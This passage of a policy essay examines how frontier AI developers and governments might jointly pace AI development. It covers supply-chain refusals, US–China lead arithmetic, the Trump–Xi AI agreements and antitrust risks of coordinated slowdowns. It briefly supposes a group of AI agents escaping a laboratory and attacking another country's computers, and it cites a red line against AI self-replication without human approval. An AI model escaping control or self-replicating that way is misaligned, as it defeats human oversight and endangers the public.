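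Suppliers have so far promised very little of this kind. Nvidia signed the Accord, but the four layers apply to companies that train and deploy models and do not require Nvidia to refuse a sale. Of the five companies that owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, Google and Meta signed the Accord, Microsoft signed the Paris Call, and Amazon and Oracle signed neither. Hugging Face, which also joined the Paris Call, could refuse to host a dangerous model, but the developer could publish it elsewhere the same day.

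Suppliers would also need to act together, because a developer refused by four cloud companies can rent from a fifth. Fewer companies would have to join further up the supply chain. A handful of companies design most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones outside China, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC needs for them. A refusal by TSMC or ASML could work where a coalition of cloud companies might fail, but it would affect only chips that have not yet been made. Neither company has much commercial reason to police AI developers, and governments ordered the largest refusal to date, the restriction on selling advanced chips to China.

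## Restraint within one country and across the US-China divide

A government can make every developer on its territory join an agreement. The United States and China each have only a handful of leading developers and could do this at home, but no authority can compel both countries. Restraint across the whole frontier would therefore require the two governments to trust each other, or at least to be able to check on each other.

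### Few developers on each side

Within the United States, the problem is free riding. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. AI shares fell after the leaders of the main laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026, and both companies had been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

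The US government could solve this by turning an industry agreement into law, so that no developer could drop out, but so far it has chosen not to. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, thinks the government would also have to remove legal barriers to coordination. He saw little interest from President Trump and doubted that Congress would act in time (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

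China also has few leading developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance are the best known, and MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi train general-purpose models too. They have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On average, each of the four American companies plans to spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba.

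Most of these Chinese developers are private companies, with varying ties to the state. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot is a start-up with Alibaba among its investors. Zhipu began at Tsinghua University and has taken money from state-backed funds. A state fund owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gives it a seat on the subsidiary's board.

The Chinese state has more power over the country's AI developers through regulation than through ownership. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet government rules, and most need a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Reviewers pay most attention to political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic, which wants Washington to tighten chip controls, points out that Chinese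 laboratories fall under the state's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction would also help Beijing enforce an agreement if it signed one.

Chinese developers have also made joint promises. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry. The signers included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to:

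- set up safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life;
- test models for safety, including by having people try to break them;
- protect their data and their computing infrastructure;
- disclose more about how they govern safety;
- do research on the safety of advanced systems.

The Chinese commitments are close to what American developers promised the White House in 2023, and they require about as little change from a careful company. They set no level of risk at which a company must stop and no penalty for breaking them. Their main value for a later agreement is that rivals have signed the same text through a body with links to the government. Zhipu is a rare connection between the Chinese and American groups because it also signed the Seoul commitments, alongside the main American developers.

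### How long a lead lasts

Amodei argues that if China doesn't slow down too, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slow by more, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He thinks those projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

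A simple formula gives the time available. Let L be the lead in months at the rival's present pace. The leader now slows to a fraction s of the rival's pace. After t months the rival has made t months of progress and the leader has made s × t, so the remaining lead is L − (1 − s)t. The leader loses it when

t = L/(1 − s).

A leader that is six months ahead and drops to half its rival's pace loses its lead after 12 months. If it stops completely, it loses the lead after six.

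If the leader works at half its rival's pace for 12 months, it loses six months of progress, the same as if it had stopped completely for six months. Slowing gently spreads the delay over a longer period but can't make it exceed the lead, which is Amodei's point.

The result changes if the rival slows down too. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, by distillation and from published research, so they may make less progress when the leader gives them less to copy. If the rival drops to a fraction r of its former pace, the lead lasts

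L/(r − s) months.

With r at 0.75 and s at 0.5, a six-month lead lasts 6/(0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months. The leader makes 12 months of progress in that time, so the delay doubles from six months to 12.

| Leader's pace (rival's former pace = 1) | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows to 0.75 | Rival slows to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | Lead stays at 6 months |
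| 0.75 | 24 months | Lead stays at 6 months | Lead grows |

Nobody has measured r. Zhipu quickly matched Mythos Preview, a model that outsiders could hardly have copied in bulk, which suggests r could be close to 1. It could exceed 1 if China saw an American slowdown as an opportunity and spent more. If r were 1.25, a leader that slowed to half its pace would lose a six-month lead in eight months.

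L is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a country can lead in mathematics or hacking while its rival leads in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in hospitals and schools. He would ask whether a gap lets one side do something to the other that the other cannot counter. By that standard, the formula needs a separate L for each dangerous ability, and the overall test scores used in most estimates are a poor substitute.

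Amodei's numbers have become harder to reconcile. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he suggested that a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead for safety and still be well in front. By 2026, most estimates put the US lead at roughly four to seven months, yet he now hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If China would otherwise match the US pace and doesn't slow down, a six-month lead can provide only six months of that time. The rest would have to come from China slowing down, either because of an agreement or because it had fewer chips and less to copy.

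### What the United States can afford

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks the formula starts from the wrong lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which he calls a lead of several years. (Epoch AI's figures imply about seven times as much.) The advantage between individual developers is only about 3.5 to one, so he estimates a 1.9-fold advantage in research speed.

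If that is right, an American developer could cut its speed almost in half and still keep pace with China. At half speed, it would move at 0.95 times its rival's pace, and a six-month lead would last 6/0.05 = 120 months. If its full speed only matched its rival's, halving it would use up the lead in 12 months. The disagreement between Parrack and Amodei therefore depends heavily on how fast American developers would pull away if they did not slow down. So far the measured gap has not widened the way Parrack's figure implies, which favours Amodei, but the figure may fit 2027 better than 2026 if AI does more of the research.

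Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow developers much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. Slowing research would also free computing power for other uses. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China spends half a unit on research. If the United States spent the same amount on research, it would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers and defenders, 17 times as much as China's remaining half. This assumes that the country has to match China's research only once. If five American developers each had to match it, the United States would have 6.5 units left, or 13 times as much as China.

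A bigger problem is that China might pool its computing power, since its government could combine several developers' chips in one project more easily than the US government could. Suppose the largest American developer uses a sixth of its country's nine units, or 1.5. Against a pooled Chinese project with one unit, it would have 1.5 times as much computing power, down from 3.5 times. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so the American developer would be only about 1.2 times as fast. If it slowed to half speed, it would lose a six-month lead in about 15 months. Having several competing developers would then be a disadvantage for the United States, even though they are few by the standards of most industries.

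The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right about the time needed, the formula supports his reasoning. If a leader six months ahead slowed to half its pace, a five-year delay would require the rival to slow to 0.55 of its former pace, almost as much as the leader. China is unlikely to slow that much unless it has agreed to.

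The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Each month of an opening pause would shorten the American lead by a month. With a six-month lead, the United States would have to finish negotiating a treaty in less than six months or resume development from a weaker position, and arms-control talks have usually taken years.

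Lifland also estimated the effects of the milder proposals. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The group's model predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are even roughly correct, the United States could adopt the longer waiting period without using up a six-month lead, but would gain only a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants.

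David Sacks and other prominent figures in Silicon Valley have the opposite worry. They argue that slowing down lets adversaries without the same qualms about safety catch up, as Berkowitz reports. Trump seems to agree, since he responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." The short lags are good evidence for part of this argument, because followers so close behind could catch up within a year. But if the American lead is larger than it looks, as Sacks has also argued, the United States could slow down for longer. His argument is strongest against a long slowdown by the United States alone, which neither Amodei nor Lifland proposes.

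### Chinese views of a slowdown

China's first official response to Amodei was hostile. On 14 September, two days after his essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He called for the open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

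The Amodei essay that Guo was answering called for restraint, but it also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in order to preserve the US lead. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese state media took it as an attempt to hold China back. They also note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. So Beijing may object to Amodei's terms and still see danger in AI.

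Chip controls are a real grievance for Chinese developers. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. To these developers, a proposal to slow down together while the controls stay in place looks like a way to keep them permanently behind.

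Some Chinese scientists have endorsed limits similar to Amodei's. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in Beijing in signing a statement on "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese signatories do not speak for their government, but they are prominent enough for officials to hear them.

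Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, thinks Beijing's position could change. He believes the foreign ministry's reply probably reflected the state of relations between the two countries, and that Chinese companies may soon see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's priorities are another reason for some hope. Brookings describes China as pursuing a different approach to AI, and the Chinese government has put great weight on spreading AI through factories and services. A limit on the most advanced training runs would interfere with that goal less than with an American strategy built around being first.

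Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. That threat would work only if Washington lifted the pressure when China complied. Amodei's plan is weakest on this point. In his second essay, he seeks coordination with China but still wants to keep export controls. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but if they stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to slow down.

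A very long lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage. The United States would want a long lead so that it had time to be careful, but China cannot be sure that the United States would use it that way.

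### What the two governments have agreed

The first of Trump and Xi Jinping's two sets of promises about AI came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

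Both governments published this agreement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the main difference is that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The passages are only a few sentences long and don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or require anything of companies. A channel could still be useful if a group of agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and began attacking computers in the other, because a quick explanation might keep the second country from treating the attack as deliberate.

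The second set came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders' third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Since he uses a similar term for AI in general, it is unclear whether the guardrails would apply to today's models or only to far more capable ones. The leaders differed in emphasis, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

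The most specific promise concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

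None of these promises limits how fast either country develops AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to take up pacing in September, along with a way to define urgent safety concerns. The dialogue gives them a forum for those discussions. An agreement on pacing would still need a measure of progress, a limit, a way to check compliance and a response to cheating, and the two governments have published nothing on any of them.

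### Two blocs compared with one field

Ten developers form 45 pairs. If five are American and five Chinese, and each government deals with its own developers, there are ten pairs within each country and one between the governments, or 21 in all. This should make bargaining easier, but it reduces free riding only if the governments take responsibility for their developers.

Return to the example in which restraint costs each developer 10 and is worth 3 to every developer. Suppose there are six developers, three in each country. One that leaves the agreement alone saves 10 and loses 3. A government that pulls out all three of its developers saves them 30, but each of the three then loses 9, or 27 altogether. The government has much less to gain because it counts the harm that its developers do to one another:

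| Who leaves | Cost saved | Benefit lost | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| A country's three developers | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| A country's four developers | 40 | 48 | −8 |

With four developers on each side, neither government would want to leave, even if the other did. But the table leaves out rivalry between the two countries. If racing while the other side waits brings a military advantage worth 20, the gain from leaving rises to 23 with three developers and 12 with four. Two blocs are easier to hold to an agreement than one field of the same size only if their governments care more about the shared danger than about getting ahead of each other.

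Misuse of released models requires restraint from everyone, so trust matters more. At the 90 percent reliability assumed earlier for each rival, one developer among ten can be only 39 percent sure of the other nine. Now suppose that each government has a 95 percent chance of controlling all its own developers, and that the other government has an 80 percent chance of keeping the deal. The chance that everyone complies rises to

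0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 72 percent.

In the earlier example, a developer needed to be at least 56 percent sure before restraint was worthwhile. Two blocs would reach that threshold, unlike ten separate developers. With the same domestic enforcement, the blocs would reach it if each government thought the other was at least 62 percent likely to keep its word.

Neither government has yet taken on this role. Without it, two groups are probably harder to bind than one, because American and Chinese developers share no regulator or courts and hardly any institutions. Blocs also fail all at once, so if a new president or a crisis over Taiwan ended the deal, five developers would be free to race on the same day.

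Checking compliance would be harder between governments than between companies. Either country could move its work into a state laboratory that companies' outside evaluators could not enter. Singer describes the science of verification as at an early stage, and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. A promise not to publish the weights of models above a hazard threshold might be the best place to start, because anyone can see whether a developer has published them, while a training run in a government data centre may leave no public trace.

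## When agreement among a few firms becomes a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or holding back supply. The conditions that would help a few AI developers hold back a dangerous model would also help them run a cartel. The developers can bargain easily and notice some kinds of cheating quickly, and few outsiders can undercut them.

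Restraint can also pay for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If they all agree to halve their spending, each saves $5 billion a year, and customers who want something better have nowhere to go. The agreement could be profitable even if the models were harmless. The earlier condition for a joint interest in restraint left this gain out. With it, developers want to restrain themselves together when

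λ × total harm avoided + gain from weaker competition > cost of restraint,

where λ is the industry's share of the avoided harm. If the gain from weaker competition exceeds the cost by itself, the developers would sign the same agreement whether or not it made anyone safer. Their willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence of their motive.

### What American law bans and what it weighs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A developer that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1.

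Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, as illegal "per se". Once someone proves such an agreement existed, the companies lose, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. It cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns output limits without further inquiry. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its competing members agree on some rules, but it ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they need such agreements, since each can sell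 a model without the others' cooperation.

Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can win three times their losses. In the first delay example, four developers gained $60 million each by waiting together, or $240 million in all. If subscribers proved that the delay had cost them $100 million, the companies would owe $300 million, more than they gained by waiting. State attorneys general can sue too, so a delay would still be legally risky even if the federal administration approved of it and declined to prosecute.

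### Why the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred members from competitive bidding. They could not discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. It called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and courts could not reopen that decision for one profession. The Court added that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act.

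The case for a joint AI delay rests on similar reasoning, since its supporters say that competition makes developers careless. The ruling also limits what companies can argue under the rule of reason. They can argue that a safety standard helps competition by attracting more buyers or making products easier to compare, but probably not that the public is safer with less competition.

Courts may allow some exceptions. Debra Valentine, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited an antitrust scholar's view that the Court would probably have worded its opinion differently if it had believed competitive bidding would make buildings collapse. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything. But he also thinks a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise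 against testing this in court, since the litigation could last for years.

Valentine draws three questions from a 1986 case about dentists who refused to give X-rays to insurers: whether the association's members have the same economic interests, whether its rules are mandatory, and whether the members together have market power. The first and third would count against frontier developers, because they sell similar products and a few of them lead the field. Concentration therefore makes an agreement harder to defend in court, even though it makes one easier to reach. A body whose members together held a tenth of the market would face much less legal risk.

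### Four AI agreements

How much legal risk developers would run depends on what they agree to do:

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the United States | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason, with little risk | Details of prices, customers or release plans |
| Common tests | Rule of reason, with little risk if voluntary | Tests that favour members' products, or a joint refusal to deal with anyone who fails |
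| A delay in releases | Possibly illegal per se | A fixed delay that applies whether or not tests find a danger |
| A cap on training | Probably the most likely to be illegal per se | No end date, or a limit that also stops harmless models |

Developers can share incident reports fairly safely if the reports describe only what a model did, how it got out of control and what stopped it. A report that also reveals when the next model will be ready could help competitors coordinate releases. Sending reports to an independent body that removes commercial details would reduce this risk.

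Shared tests resemble the product standards that many industries write. According to Valentine, voluntary guidelines carry little antitrust risk, even if an association publicly names the companies that ignore them. The danger is that members will design a standard to keep a competitor out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic electrical conduit asked a fire-safety association to approve its product, which competed with steel conduit. Steel interests recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Although the association's code was nominally voluntary, many states had made it law, and builders were unlikely to use an unapproved product. An AI test could become just as important if cloud companies or government departments refused to deal with developers that had not passed it.

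A joint delay is legally riskier because its purpose is to keep products off the market for a time. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers then stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but developers have little assurance that their rivals will stop too. If they all sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and orders the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a shared contract, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

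It is hard to design a pause that avoids the legal problem, because the terms that make it credible, such as commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties, also help prove that the companies have an agreement. A secret or vague understanding would be harder to prove but much easier to break.

A cap on training goes further than a release delay because it limits research as well as sales. It would hold back a model that is better at medicine or translation along with one that is better at hacking. A cap also tends to preserve the ranking of the companies that agree to it. If the danger comes from training or internal use, however, delaying releases would not address it, so safety might require a cap even though that agreement carries the greatest legal risk.

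Developers can face a claim for damages over very little coordination. On 18 September 2026, after calls that month for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they rely mainly on the endorsements of Amodei's 12 September essay, and on July's open letter from AI employees. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because the executives endorsed a direction in public without saying how much they would slow down or when, and courts usually require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike.

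European Union law has a similar prohibition, which specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development, but it also has a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Companies can therefore try to justify even a serious restriction, although they rarely succeed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, a case similar to the American carmakers' case of 1969.

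### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In his September essay, Amodei said the government should mediate discussions between laboratories "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

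Whether developers need an antitrust waiver may depend on what they agree to do. They can already do much of the work on incident reports and tests without one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a waiver for conversations would not clearly protect a company that then carried out the slowdown it had discussed. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

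Members of Congress had proposed exemptions before the September essay. In June 2026 the Ohio Republican Latta (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and theft. It would also let them jointly delay or limit the training or release of AI if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC in writing. The amendment would cover all four agreements above, or at least the forms that address those risks.

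Latta's text has some strong safeguards. A company that claimed the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, and either agency could ask a court to stop the arrangement. Other provisions are weak:

- The companies would have to give notice of a delay, but they would not have to wait for approval.
- The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn the terms.
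- The text says explicitly that the information-sharing part does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for joint delays.
- The exemption has no expiry date.

The listed risks also include copying that benefits China or a company it controls. Developers could therefore defend a joint delay as a way to prevent distillation, which threatens their revenue as well as national security.

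In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that puts more emphasis on espionage. It would let companies share threat information and coordinate defensive measures, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The announcement quotes a Google executive in support but does not mention joint delays. A House bill on sharing information about frontier-model risks, introduced the same day, went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

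A broad antitrust exemption faces strong opposition. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

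Many of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither a letter nor an opinion would stop subscribers from suing. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the two agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into replacing their general guidance on collaboration between competitors, which the previous administration had withdrawn. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, told the agencies that joint work on AI can help competition, and that they should look for effects such as lower output, exclusion or suppressed innovation. Joint tests would be easy to defend by that standard, unlike a training cap.

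### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks and many supporters of open-source AI suspect that the leading developers want safety rules for this reason. Their argument runs:

1. The rules cost new and small developers more than established ones.
2. The established developers wrote the rules, or had most influence over them.
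3. The rules make the public only slightly safer.

Therefore the rules mainly protect established developers from competition.

Compliance costs often weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the leading developers to drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. It raises particular concern about open-weight models. A rule requiring developers to monitor their users or withdraw a model on demand would be routine for a company that keeps its weights private but impossible for one that has published them.

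Size thresholds are the usual way to protect competition. California's revenue threshold, for example, spares a typical start-up the law's strictest duties. But a developer small enough to be exempt from them can still build a model that crosses a hazard threshold. The state could keep duties light for small companies without exempting dangerous models by paying for the tests itself or charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.

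The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are designing their own Standards Authority. Claims Journal reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's July plan for a standards body, although their companies compete fiercely. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says Anthropic first opposed the bill and later gave it only hedged support. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations outside the industry also want strict rules. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government and not by AI companies.

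The third premise matters most, because a rule that prevented a catastrophe could be worthwhile even if it raised entrants' costs and those who wrote it profited. Critics can point out that a limit on American companies gains only months when followers are so close behind, and that the September Accord requires little that a careful company would not do anyway. These are good objections to weak rules, but they do not show that an enforceable limit would achieve little. A few months can be enough for defenders to repair software flaws that a new model can exploit.

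The leading developers would also lose money from a delay. A leader earns the most while its newest model is ahead, and if it waits three months while a follower five months behind keeps working, its lead shrinks to two months. The delay protects the leaders from competition only if it binds the followers too, or if the leaders can use it to keep new developers out.

Past losses are less convincing evidence of good faith. In mid-2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its two best models for several weeks, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models (Fortune, 2026). Both companies called the restrictions excessive. This suggests they do not welcome every restriction, but each was losing ground to rivals at the time. A delay that applied equally to all the leading developers would hurt each of them much less.

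President Trump and his administration have made two objections that are hard to reconcile. Trump asked why the companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented, while his administration described their request for an exemption as digging a moat. A rule could bankrupt the companies or protect them from competitors, depending on which firms it binds and how much compliance costs them, so a charge of regulatory capture has to concern a particular rule, not safety rules in general.

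### Competition policy and restraint

Policies that keep AI competitive could make joint restraint harder. If an authority blocks a merger between two leading developers, an agreement has to include one more firm than it would have after the merger. If a government pays for open-weight models, more people get capabilities that the leading developers might want to withhold. Protecting the leaders from competition would avoid both problems, but they could use the power this gave them for other purposes and keep it after the danger had passed.

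People who work on competition disagree about whether AI has a competition problem. FAS, a science-policy organisation, says a few companies have a near-monopoly over AI and make it hard for smaller ones to compete. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, saw no justification for hasty antitrust enforcement against the investments and partnerships behind AI. Chilson (2025) told Congress that AI was vibrant and competitive, and that overregulation was the biggest threat to it.

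The conflict with restraint is much greater for open models than for mergers. If each rival again has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, each of five developers can be 66 percent sure that all its rivals will comply. A merger that left four developers would raise this to 73 percent. That modest gain would come with a permanent loss of competition and leave one fewer company able to expose what the others were hiding. In the earlier hypothetical industry, by contrast, the spread of dangerous capabilities from three developers to ten cut the figure from 81 to 39 percent.

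Governments can therefore enforce merger law against frontier developers without weakening restraint much. They can also support open-weight models that are well below any hazard threshold, which would give customers cheaper alternatives without spreading a dangerous ability. Competition and restraint conflict mainly over open models near the threshold, where a government would have to decide whether the added competition is worth the risk.

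Access to chips and cloud computing creates another conflict between competition and safety. The FTC said it was "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026). If it found a cloud company favouring its own models, it might require the company to give all developers equal access. That would help new developers but could prevent the company from refusing an unsafe one. An order requiring equal access for all developers that pass the same public test would preserve competition while letting the company refuse those that fail.

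There is also a case for letting one developer pull ahead. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that a race without a finish line tends to end with a single dominant leader, and that a leader with a wide margin has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Such a leader could be careful without any agreement. But its customers would have no alternative and no rival could easily check its claims, so the public would depend almost entirely on its managers' judgment unless the government supervised it.

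### Independence, supervision and open membership

An independent board is meant to stop companies from writing rules for their own benefit. A Council on Foreign Relations article on an AI regulator compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The article warns that even a board with a majority of public members can come to serve other interests. It also proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools.

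Independent funding would make it much harder to argue that the board had been captured. But the board might still not learn what it needs to know, because developers now decide which models outsiders can test and on what terms. The Council proposal therefore treats guaranteed access as essential to independence. Valentine notes that ordinary procedures such as hearings, written records and published reasons also help courts tell a genuine safety decision from an attempt to exclude a competitor.

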